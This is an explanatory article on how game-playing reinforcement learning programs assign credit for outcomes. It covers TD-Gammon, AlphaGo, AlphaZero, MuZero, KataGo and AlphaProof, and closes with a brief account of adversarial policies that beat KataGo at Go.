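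Schulman and colleagues tried this on simulated control tasks. The best values of λ were between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a two-legged robot to run. Setting λ = 0 gave too much bias and poor results. For teaching the robot to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well. These tasks gave a reward at every time step, such as a reward for forward speed, so the results support the general trade-off between bias and noise but don't show which λ works best when the only reward comes at the end.

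With a single final reward, a λ below 1 makes the critic more important as episodes get longer. At λ = 0.95, a result that arrives 200 steps after an action has a weight of about 0.00004 in that action's estimate, so nearly all of the action's credit has to come from changes in the critic's predictions.

Schulman and colleagues also included a discount factor, γ, which multiplies λ in the formula. Lowering γ also reduces noise, but it biases the estimate even when the critic is perfect, because late rewards count for less. Lowering λ adds bias only when the critic is wrong, which is probably why the best λ was lower than the best γ in their experiments.

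The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues updated the policy before retraining the critic on the same episodes. If the critic had first memorized how those episodes turned out, every TD error would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing.

### TD-Gammon

The best-known early success of TD learning was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers around a board, and a player can block an opposing checker or hit it and send it back. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each one, so the number of continuations grows several hundredfold with every turn. In the 1990s no computer could search very deeply through them, so a strong program had to evaluate positions well.

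*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon. A neural network took a description of the board and estimated the chances of four outcomes: a normal win or a "gammon", which counts double, for either side. On each turn the program scored the position after every legal move and played the move with the best expected result for the side whose turn it was. It played both sides, starting from random weights. After each move it updated the weights with Sutton's TD(λ) formula, which compares each prediction with the next one. At the end of the game, the actual outcome replaced the next prediction. In the 1992 experiments λ was 0.7 and the learning rate was 0.1.

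It wasn't obvious that this would work. The theory didn't cover it, and Tesauro worried that a network learning from its own play might settle on a bad strategy that was consistent with its predictions. The first games were also terrible. Two random players can take hundreds or thousands of moves to finish a game that good players finish in 50 or 60.

Within a few thousand games, the backgammon network had learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving its own checkers exposed, and build blocking points. These early lessons are simple enough to express as a weighted sum of what is on each part of the board. The network took tens of thousands of games to learn subtler ideas, such as that a point can be valuable early in the game and a liability later.

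The cleanest test used 198 inputs that described only the raw board position. With 40 hidden units (the network's intermediate nodes) and 200,000 games of self-play, the network played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features designed by hand. Boyan (1992) reimplemented the method and confirmed Tesauro's results.

Tesauro then gave the network Neurogammon's features as well, and later versions looked two or three turns ahead when choosing a move. The results below come from *Applications and Case Studies*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. The chapter reports that the first version trained on 300,000 games, not 200,000, and lists 80 hidden units for version 3.0 in one place and 160 in another.

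| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Opponents | Result | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 40 | 300,000 | other programs | tied for best | – |
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | various grandmasters | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 80 or 160 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | +6 in 20 games | +0.30 |

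For comparison, Tesauro reported that most commercial programs of the time lost well over a point per game to world-class players. Because dice add so much chance, a few dozen games is a small sample, and the differences between the later versions could easily be luck. Rollouts provide more reliable evidence. In a rollout, a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and averages the results. According to the textbook chapter, a later rollout analysis gave version 3.1 a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving its checkers and a "slight edge" in doubling the stakes.

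TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For 30 years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved a checker to a spot where the opponent could easily hit it, hoping to gain a strong point. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers, which also scored better in its rollouts. A few leading players tried this and did well, and within a few years the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments.

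Only the raw-board result shows how well self-taught values work on their own, because the master-level programs also used expert features and some search. The dice also helped by forcing the program to explore, and other researchers have argued that the properties of backgammon contributed more to the program's success than TD learning did.

### Errors that cancel

Tesauro found that TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing moves at master level often requires much finer distinctions. The program could still play well because its errors were similar for similar positions, and all the moves it considers on a turn start from the same board and change it only slightly. If it overrates one resulting position by 0.10 points and another by 0.11, its comparison between them is wrong by only 0.01.

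A value function that predicts results accurately can also rank moves wrongly. Tesauro gave an example of two moves whose true chances of winning are 84.6% and 84.0%. One network estimates 84.2% and 84.3%, which is nearly perfect, but picks the wrong move. Another estimates 71.9% and 62.1% and picks the right one despite its much larger errors.

Tesauro found a milder version of this in real training, on a simplified endgame for which a computer can calculate the exact chances. The networks chose moves well even though their estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points and good play required distinctions of one point or less. As training continued, their predictions kept improving, but their choice of moves usually peaked after some tens of thousands of games and then got worse. Tesauro suggested that the networks might have been adapting to positions from their own play that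 differed from the test positions, or that smaller prediction errors don't guarantee better moves.

An error shared by every prediction also does limited damage to credit assignment. If every prediction in a game is 0.1 too high, the differences between successive predictions are still correct, and only the last step, which compares a prediction with the actual result, gets the wrong credit. An error that changes from one position to the next does more damage, as when the critic underrated only the position after a strong opening.

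In the simplified endgame, the predictions tended to get worse toward the end of the game. This is a problem for TD learning because it trains earlier predictions on later ones. The full program had a similar weakness. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought it judged complicated positions far better than he did, but that humans could often beat it in technical endings by calculating the best play. Tesauro expected that searching one turn deeper would eliminate many of those mistakes.

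## What does tree search add to a value function?

A played game shows what followed the learner's moves, but not what would have followed the alternatives. Most positions from the middle of a game never recur, so the learner usually can't try a different move in the same position later. A value function generalizes from similar positions to estimate how the alternatives would have turned out, but its errors can be larger than the difference between two good moves. Tree search compares the moves directly by going back to the position, trying each one on a simulated board, and looking at what follows.

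### Rollouts in backgammon

By the early 1990s, backgammon players were using rollouts to check their decisions. Tesauro explains that an analyst plays out several thousand games from the position after each candidate move. The move with the best average result is presumably the right one.

One of Tesauro's examples comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made the obvious play, which three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's play used two of the four moves differently, and a long rollout scored it nearly a tenth of a point higher.

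Ignoring gammons and doubled stakes, a tenth of a point is a difference of 5 percentage points in the chance of winning. By the earlier formula, n = 2/δ², detecting that difference takes 800 games from each position. Each result is as noisy as under uniform credit, but every game in a rollout starts from the position being studied. The analyst can therefore collect 800 games for each option in a choice that a player might face only once in a lifetime.

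The drawback is the amount of computation. Playing out two candidate moves 5,000 times each takes 10,000 games, so the 1.5 million games in TD-Gammon's longest training run would be enough for only 150 decisions. According to Tesauro, each decision usually took several hours of processor time.

Experts trusted rollouts for comparing moves, even from a commercial program of only intermediate strength. Weak play later in the game probably hurts both candidate moves about equally, so most of the error cancels in the comparison. Rollouts by such programs were less reliable for deciding when to double the stakes, because that decision depends on the actual chance of winning.

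### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) makes these comparisons with less computation. It mostly explores the moves that look best so far, and it can stop a continuation early and use a value function in place of the final result. Both matter in Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. These figures come from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

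The program builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches with each move. For every move a from a position s in the tree, it stores three numbers. N(s,a) is how many times the search has tried the move, Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the move led to, and P(s,a) is the probability that a policy network gave the move before the search tried it. The search consists of many simulations, each with four steps.

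The first step is selection. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score, where the score is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

This rule is called PUCT. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network favors and the search has seldom tried, and the constant c sets its size. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so Q matters most in a long search. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so a move that works only against a bad reply loses value once the search finds a good reply.

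When the program reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position there (expansion), and the policy network supplies a probability for each legal move. It then estimates the outcome from that position (evaluation). AlphaGo averaged two estimates, one from a value network and one from a single fast rollout to the end of the game. Finally, the program carries the estimate v back to the start and updates the average of every move along the way (backup):

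new Q = (N · Q + v) / (N + 1)

If a move has had nine visits averaging 0.50 and the tenth reaches a position worth 0.90, its new average is (9 × 0.50 + 0.90)/10 = 0.54.

A small change like this can redirect the search. Suppose there are only two moves, A and B. The policy network gave A 90% and B 10%, and after 100 visits A has had 91 and B nine. Both average 0.50, and c is 1. A's score is 0.50 + 0.9 × 10/92 = 0.598 and B's is 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/10 = 0.600, so the next simulation tries B. If that visit reaches the position worth 0.90, B's average rises to 0.54 and its score to 0.631, so the next simulation tries B again. If the averages then stay at 0.54 and 0.50, B's share of all visits rises to about 18% after 200 simulations, 36% after 800 and 50% after 1,600.

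When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, because a move with only a few visits can have a high average by luck.

The 0.04 gap between the two averages estimates how much larger B's advantage is than A's. The program gets this estimate before the game ends, by comparing both moves from the same position. The estimate still depends on the value network's evaluations. If the network rated every position at 0.50, both averages would stay at 0.50 and the visits would follow the policy network's initial preferences. Only simulations that reached the end of the game would add information, because the rules determine the result there.

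### AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy network to imitate expert moves, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. They then improved it with REINFORCE on games against earlier versions of itself. After 1.28 million games (10,000 batches of 128), the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Uniform credit therefore worked in a game of about 150 moves, at least for a policy that already played well.

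The value network was harder to train. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the winner from every position in the human games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it trained on but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorize the results of games instead of learning to judge positions. The 29 million positions came from only 160,000 games, so there were about 180 positions for each independent result.

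To fix this, the researchers generated more than 30 million new games and took one position from each. They started each game with the imitation network, inserted one random move for variety, and let the stronger network play both sides to the end. They added the position after the random move to the training set, along with the game's final result. The error on training positions rose to 0.226, but the error on new positions was now close to it, at 0.234, so what the network had learned carried over to positions it hadn't seen.

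One evaluation by AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts played by the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. The developers also used Elo ratings to measure how much each part of the program contributed. On this scale, a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
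| Search with the value network only | 2177 |
| Search with rollouts only | 2416 |
| Search with both | 2890 |

Adding search to the policy network gained 660 points even without rollouts. Combining the value network with rollouts probably worked best because they have different weaknesses. The value network approximates the results of strong play, while a rollout gives an exact result for weaker play.

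The search worked better with move probabilities from the imitation network than with those from the stronger network trained by REINFORCE. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. A search has to compare alternatives, so a policy that plays better on its own can be less useful for guiding it.

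### Training on the search

AlphaGo used search to choose its moves in matches but not to train its policy network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) put the search inside the training loop. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games or rollouts. A single network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v.

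AlphaGo Zero played against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. For each position it stored the search's visit counts, converted into probabilities π, and the final result z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. It then adjusted the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value to predict the result. The second trains the policy to match the search's visit counts, and the third discourages large weights.

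The value term doesn't divide the credit, since every position in the game gets the same result, with the sign reversed for the other player. The policy term doesn't include the result. In the example with moves A and B, the policy would learn to raise B from 10% to about 50% whether the program won or lost. As long as the search evaluates moves correctly, good moves get credit and bad moves don't, regardless of who won the game.

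The final result still matters because it trains the values that guide the search. AlphaGo Zero's values have to agree with who won, whereas Samuel's scores only had to agree with later scores. The developers also used final results to check when the program should resign. To save time, it resigned when its estimated chance of winning was very low, but in 10% of games they turned resignation off and played to the end. They used those games to ensure that fewer than 5% of resignations came in games the program could have won.

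The search also gives the policy far more to learn from than one bit per game. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the program makes up to 240,000 evaluations for each final result. It computes them from the rules and from what the network has learned from earlier results, so they add no outside information.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search at play time and 3,055 without it. The 2,130-point gap shows that the policy had learned only part of what search could add.

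AlphaGo Zero trained on more than one position per game. Its three-day run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 290 positions for every game. Combining the policy and value networks seems to have helped prevent memorization. When Silver and colleagues trained the combined network on the same human games, with little weight on the value term, its errors were 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on new ones. During self-play, the program also trained only on its latest 500,000 games, so new results kept replacing old ones.

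In Go, ladders are long forced sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about them early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than many subtler ideas.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first program to show that a general method could also be strong, since the best chess and shogi programs had relied on techniques specific to each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program it played, examined 70 million. A program can play well with much less search if it is good at choosing which positions to examine and estimating what they are worth.

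All these programs need the rules of the game, because the search has to compute the position each move leads to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that removes this requirement. It converts the board or screen into a list of numbers. A learned model takes those numbers and a possible action and predicts the next list, along with any reward. Another part of the network predicts the policy and value from each list, and the search uses these predictions.

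MuZero's model learns only to predict rewards, values and search probabilities up to five moves ahead, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board and can ignore details that don't affect those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although it still received the legal moves for the current position.

MuZero kept the final result as its value target in board games. It was also tested on 57 Atari video games, in which an episode can last 108,000 frames. For these, the target was the sum of the rewards from the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that, which is a form of bootstrapping.

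To test what search contributes to training, Schrittwieser and colleagues retrained the network without search on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, using Q-learning, which trains action values towards later action values. The network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that search provides a stronger learning signal, because Q-learning's targets are biased and noisy. This evidence comes from a single game, but a second test on the same game supports it. Programs that ran more simulations per move during training improved faster, even when all of them used the same amount of search in the final test. Surprisingly, six simulations per move were enough for effective learning, although the game has eight possible actions.

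By the end of training, MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy alone. More simulations helped slightly, up to about 100. In Go, much longer searches kept improving its play. The developers suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari, which would make looking further ahead less useful.

A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, repeated the search on old episodes with the latest network, so its evaluation of each move could improve as the network's value estimates did, even though the episode's outcome was fixed. With 200 million frames of experience per game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier method that learned without a model.

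### Predicting more than the winner

AlphaGo Zero's value function was still trained on only one result per game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program that gets more training signal from each game. A Go result depends on which player owns each of the board's 361 points at the end, so KataGo's network is trained to predict the final owner of every point and the final score as well as the winner.

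Suppose the program loses because it wrongly thought a group of stones in one corner was safe. The result shows the overall prediction was wrong, but not which part of the board was responsible. The ownership prediction is wrong mainly in that corner, so the correction goes there. Wu expected the network to need fewer games to assign credit correctly.

Wu tested this by training a version without the ownership and score predictions for about two days. After the same amount of computation, its Elo rating was 1139, compared with 1329 for the full program. It had needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full program to reach 1139. Wu removed six improvements one at a time, and removing these predictions had the largest effect. The benefit lasted to the end of these runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals.

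KataGo's network predicts who will own each point, but according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the program doesn't use those predictions to choose its moves. Predicting ownership therefore doesn't carry the same risk as rewarding a chess program for captures, because KataGo isn't rewarded for collecting territory in a game it is losing. The method needs a result that can be divided into parts, and checkmate has no obvious equivalent of Go's 361 separately owned points.

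Wu also identified a conflict between training the value and training the policy. For a fixed amount of computation, shorter searches allow more games, and so more results to train the value on. But a search that is too short mostly reproduces the move probabilities the policy already gave, as when move B had only 18% of the visits after 200 simulations. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes the same point about training on limited hardware, where short searches can produce many positions but do little to improve the policy.

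KataGo's solution was to run a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a much shorter one on the rest. Only the full searches went into the training data, while the short ones helped finish games quickly. Without this technique, training took about 1.37 times as long. Together with Wu's other changes, it let KataGo surpass ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 GPU-years of computation instead of 74. (A GPU is the type of chip commonly used to train neural networks.)

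### How much of the search does the network learn?

A program that plays better with search may have learned better moves, or the search may be correcting the same mistakes in every game. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, separated the two effects in Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. They added tactical rules that pointed the search towards urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent about to win, and could switch these rules on or off separately during training and testing.

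Programs trained and tested without the rules found the necessary defensive move in 13.8% of the Gomoku test positions and 0.6% of the Go positions. Programs trained with the rules but tested without them found it in 26.3% and 33.8%, so their networks had learned some of what the rules provided. Every program scored nearly 100% when the rules were on during the test, but this shows little about learning, because the rules forced the search to play a necessary move.

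What the networks learned didn't generalize well. In a separate comparison, training with the rules improved defense by 17.3 percentage points in familiar types of position but by only 1.3 points in new ones. The networks were small and trained briefly, so these percentages may not apply to a program like AlphaGo Zero. But they do show that a search can find the right move many times without the network learning the general reason for it.

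A different experiment suggests that search may be less important for learning values than AlphaZero's success implied. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained programs that looked only one move ahead. For each position, the program evaluated every legal move and trained the position's value towards that of the best one:

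target for V(s) = max_a [R(s,a) − γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the position after move a. V(s′) has a minus sign because it is the value for the opponent, who moves next. If a move ends the game, R is the result and there is no next value to subtract. The final result therefore enters only at the last move and spreads backwards through the predictions, as in TD learning.

Boige and colleagues compared this method with AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could measure exactly how wrong each value was. The one-move method learned more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero. Choosing moves with those values and no deeper search was competitive with AlphaZero's play and used much less computation.

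One likely reason is that AlphaZero's target includes every later mistake. If a program reaches a winning position and then loses because it tries an experimental move, AlphaZero's value for that position moves towards a loss. The one-move method uses the best available move instead of the one played, so the experiment doesn't lower the value. However, this method doesn't check values directly against the final result. Theorists had expected its combination of neural networks, bootstrapping and experimental moves to be unstable, but it trained steadily in all the games tested.

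The method still needs to compare moves, which it does by trying every legal move from the same position. Deeper search also still helped turn the values into strong play. In early experiments on Othello and 9×9 Go, where no perfect solver was available, an existing AlphaZero-style program played better when its search used the new values with the same number of simulations.

Both approaches still require playing games to the end. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) points out that AlphaZero needs a lot of computation when games are long, because it starts every game from the empty board. Several methods therefore start training games from later positions. One begins near the end of the game and gradually moves the start back towards the opening. Another, Go-Exploit, stores positions from earlier games or searches and starts new games from those.

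## Which features of games make this work?

A training game can start from a stored position only because a program can set up any board instantly. Value functions, TD learning and tree search all depend on conveniences like this, which are easy to overlook because almost every board game has them.

One feature is that every game ends. A learner that trains only on final results learns nothing from a game that goes on forever, and two beginners moving at random could easily produce one. Tesauro explained that this doesn't happen in backgammon because checkers move only forward unless the opponent hits them, and the dice disrupt any repeating pattern. Even networks with random weights therefore finish their games, though these games are far longer than normal ones. In a game without dice, poor players could repeat the same few moves indefinitely. Most versions of Go prevent this with a superko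 rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position.

Both players can also see the whole state of the game, so two different situations never look the same to the value function. In poker, the same visible cards can mean a win or a loss depending on the opponent's hand, and a value based on the visible cards alone averages the two. (Even Go needs some care here. Under superko, the legal moves depend on earlier positions as well as the current one.)

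The rules determine the winner exactly, so the chain of predictions in TD learning ends in a result that nobody has to estimate. If the results were systematically wrong, the error would spread back along the chain to every earlier position.

The program also has a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run, because the rules completely specify the game. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. Two people playing ten-minute games would need 28 years of continuous play to finish the 1.5 million games in TD-Gammon's longest training run. Tesauro pointed out another advantage: in a simulated game, an action is just a choice from a list of possible next positions. A robot has to learn how its motor commands produce movement before it can make such a choice.

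A game position is data, so the program can copy it, try a move, and return to the original. Rollouts and tree search need this to compare two moves from the same position. A robot that drops a glass can't go back to the moment before and try a firmer grip.

The learner can also play unlimited new games, so it doesn't have to reuse old results until it memorizes them, as AlphaGo's first value network did. Tesauro warned in 1995 that applications such as robot control and financial trading might lack these advantages. A trading program, for example, might have only a fixed amount of historical data. He recommended starting with tasks where a computer can simulate most or all of the environment, such as planning a robot's path.

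Finally, the program can play against itself. Every decisive game has a winner, so self-play produces successes from the start, even when both sides play badly. It also keeps the win rate near one half, where results can carry the most information.

### What the dice add

One advantage backgammon has over chess and Go is its dice, which expose the learner to varied positions. Without dice, a program that always picks the move it rates highest will play the same game against itself every time until its weights change. It may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on what Tesauro called a "horrible strategy" that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already run into this problem with checkers and Go. For games without dice, Tesauro suggested randomizing the starting positions or choosing moves according to probabilities.

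Dice also make the value function smoother. Under perfect play, the value of a backgammon position is a probability, and moving one checker usually changes it only a little. A chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one pawn can change one into another. Because a neural network generalizes from similar positions, the smoother function should be easier to learn.

A third advantage is that simple strategies can produce decent play. Using the weighted sum it learned first, TD-Gammon already played better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro doubted that a program would start so well in chess or Go, because the value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it.

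AlphaZero later mastered both games, which have no dice, so none of these advantages is necessary. But AlphaZero had a much larger network than TD-Gammon and searched before every move, whereas TD-Gammon did its early learning without search.

### Learning from wins alone

*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) tested how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to backgammon itself by training a network without TD learning. The network had 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. In each generation, a program created a challenger by adding small random changes to the champion's weights, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

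This method, known as hill-climbing, credits the wins to a random change in the whole player, without determining which moves won the game.

Luck was a serious problem because a lucky novice could displace a better player. In an early version, a successful challenger replaced the champion outright, and the networks improved quickly before sinking "into mediocrity". Moving the champion only 5% of the way toward the challenger limited the damage. Pollack and Blair also had the networks play in pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, so two identical players would always split a pair. The challenger had to win three games out of four at first, five out of six after 10,000 generations, and seven out of eight after 70,000.

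After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%. The method needed some tuning. In ten more runs with the same schedule, only one network was competitive. All ten were competitive when they instead waited to raise the requirement until more than 15% of challengers were succeeding.

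They then tested whether an equal opponent matters. In these runs, the champion and the challenger each played a third network with the same dice, and the weights changed only if the champion lost all its games and the challenger won all its games. Against a fixed weak opponent, learning was fast at first, then tapered off as the learner began to win most of its games. Against a fixed strong opponent, learning was very slow until the learner started winning more often. Using the current champion as the third network outperformed all the runs with fixed opponents.

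As a rough model, suppose the champion and the challenger each play one game against the same opponent, and each wins independently with probability p. The chance that the champion loses and the challenger wins is p(1 − p). This is 25% when the opponent is equally strong, but only about 5% when the opponent is so weak or strong that p is 95% or 5%, so most comparisons with such an opponent change nothing.

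Pollack and Blair also thought it mattered that the outcome of a backgammon game stays uncertain for so long. They took positions from games their final network played against itself and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice. As long as the two sides could still hit or block each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%. Even at those extremes, the result provides about 0.6 bits of information. If an early blunder leaves only a 1% chance of winning, the result provides about 0.08 bits.

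Self-play can also get stuck in what Pollack and Blair called a "mediocre stable state". Two copies of a program may settle into drawing every game or playing one narrow style, where neither exposes the other's weaknesses. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep pushing the players out of familiar positions.

Pollack and Blair concluded that TD learning had given TD-Gammon some advantage but "was not essential for its success". They gave more of the credit to self-play and the dynamics of backgammon. They did not think hill-climbing was generally as good as reinforcement learning, and they expected self-play with either hill-climbing or TD learning to fail on many other problems of this size.

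### Tesauro's reply

The argument depended on the claim that their networks were about as good as Tesauro's from 1992. Tesauro had never tested those networks against PUBEVAL, so he played 10,000 games with each one and reported the results in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), in the same journal.

| Training method | Hidden units | Wins against PUBEVAL |
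|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing (Pollack and Blair) | 20 | about 40%, at best 45% |
| Hill-climbing (Tesauro's replication) | 20 | at best 41% |
| TD learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| TD learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| TD learning | 40 | 60.2% |

The TD network with 20 hidden units had almost the same design as Pollack and Blair's. Tesauro estimated the difference in strength between them at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, which is about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. Even the TD network with 10 hidden units did better than the best hill-climber.

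Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of what was on the board. PUBEVAL consists of two such sums, one used only for the final race, so a network that had learned anything more complex should have been able to beat it. In his replication, the weights were still very small when progress stopped, and a network with very small weights behaves like a weighted sum. His explanation fits the evidence well, though he called it a working hypothesis.

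The reply refutes the claim of equal skill, and with it most of the case that TD learning was inessential. But Pollack and Blair were still partly right, because a learner that made no attempt to work out which moves mattered became a respectable backgammon player. Neither side ran the same comparison on another game, so the evidence that backgammon's openness caused this is indirect. Pollack and Blair were also right to recommend that, once a learning method works well on a task, researchers try the weakest possible method on it to see how much of the success is due to the task.

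### Proving theorems

If these features matter, the same methods should work on a non-game task that has them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program based on AlphaZero, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with software that checks every step. The state is the list of available facts and remaining goals. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof.

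| Feature | Go | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed ending | superko prevents endless repetition | the search stops at a proof, a disproof or a limit on computation |
| Visible state | the board and its history | all current facts and goals |
| Exact result | the rules determine the winner | Lean checks the proof |
| Simulator | the rules | Lean carries out each tactic |
| Return to any position | yes | yes, the program saves and restores states |
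| Unlimited episodes | yes, from an empty board | only with a supply of new problems |
| Equal opponent | a copy of the program | none |

AlphaProof makes even fuller use of backtracking than AlphaZero does. AlphaZero has to commit to each move because the opponent then replies. A proof has no opponent, so AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and doesn't commit to any step until it has a complete proof.

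AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the value of a state estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, AlphaProof searches for a proof of each separately and counts only the longest branch. This is close to Newell's idea of dividing credit among subgoals, in which a subgoal can get credit merely for turning up in successful attempts. Lean removes that danger by guaranteeing that proving all the parts proves the whole.

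Once the search finds a proof, the network trains on the tactics in that proof. It doesn't train on failed attempts, so good steps in those attempts are never penalized.

Self-play can reach a huge variety of Go positions from an empty board, but no single starting point leads to all of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. The translation took as much computing as running one of Google's AI chips for roughly 100,000 days, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

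Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems right on the first try. These errors hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, with an exact check on the result. In the competition, a proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points, so experts translated those problems by hand.

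Without an opponent, AlphaProof also had no guarantee of any successes. One of two random Go players will win, but random text almost never proves a theorem. AlphaProof's network therefore started by learning from a large amount of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human proofs. During reinforcement learning, another component chose the problems, which served much the same purpose as an opponent of equal strength. It favored new problems and those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, and gave low priority to those that AlphaProof always or never solved.

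At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of computation on each. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem and trained on them. On past Olympiad problems, it solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search on one chip, and training on variants raised this to 58.3%.

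Later systems did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. Aristotle, which still uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also each produced formal solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

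So the methods don't need a game, and carefully chosen problems can replace an opponent. It is less clear how far the methods could have got in mathematics without human proofs to start from.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Go has every feature on the list, and KataGo is far stronger than people in games without a handicap. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Even with that advantage, he couldn't say he would beat it consistently, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

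Yet a program that loses to human amateurs can beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* described an opponent that was trained only to defeat KataGo and won more than 97% of their games. It played against a fixed copy, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

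The attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that the program still predicts a win with high confidence for many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

Its value function is therefore badly wrong in these positions, which also misplaces the credit. While the predictions stay high, the TD errors are close to zero, even for the fatal mistake. Almost all the blame is assigned when the predictions finally collapse, many moves after the mistake.

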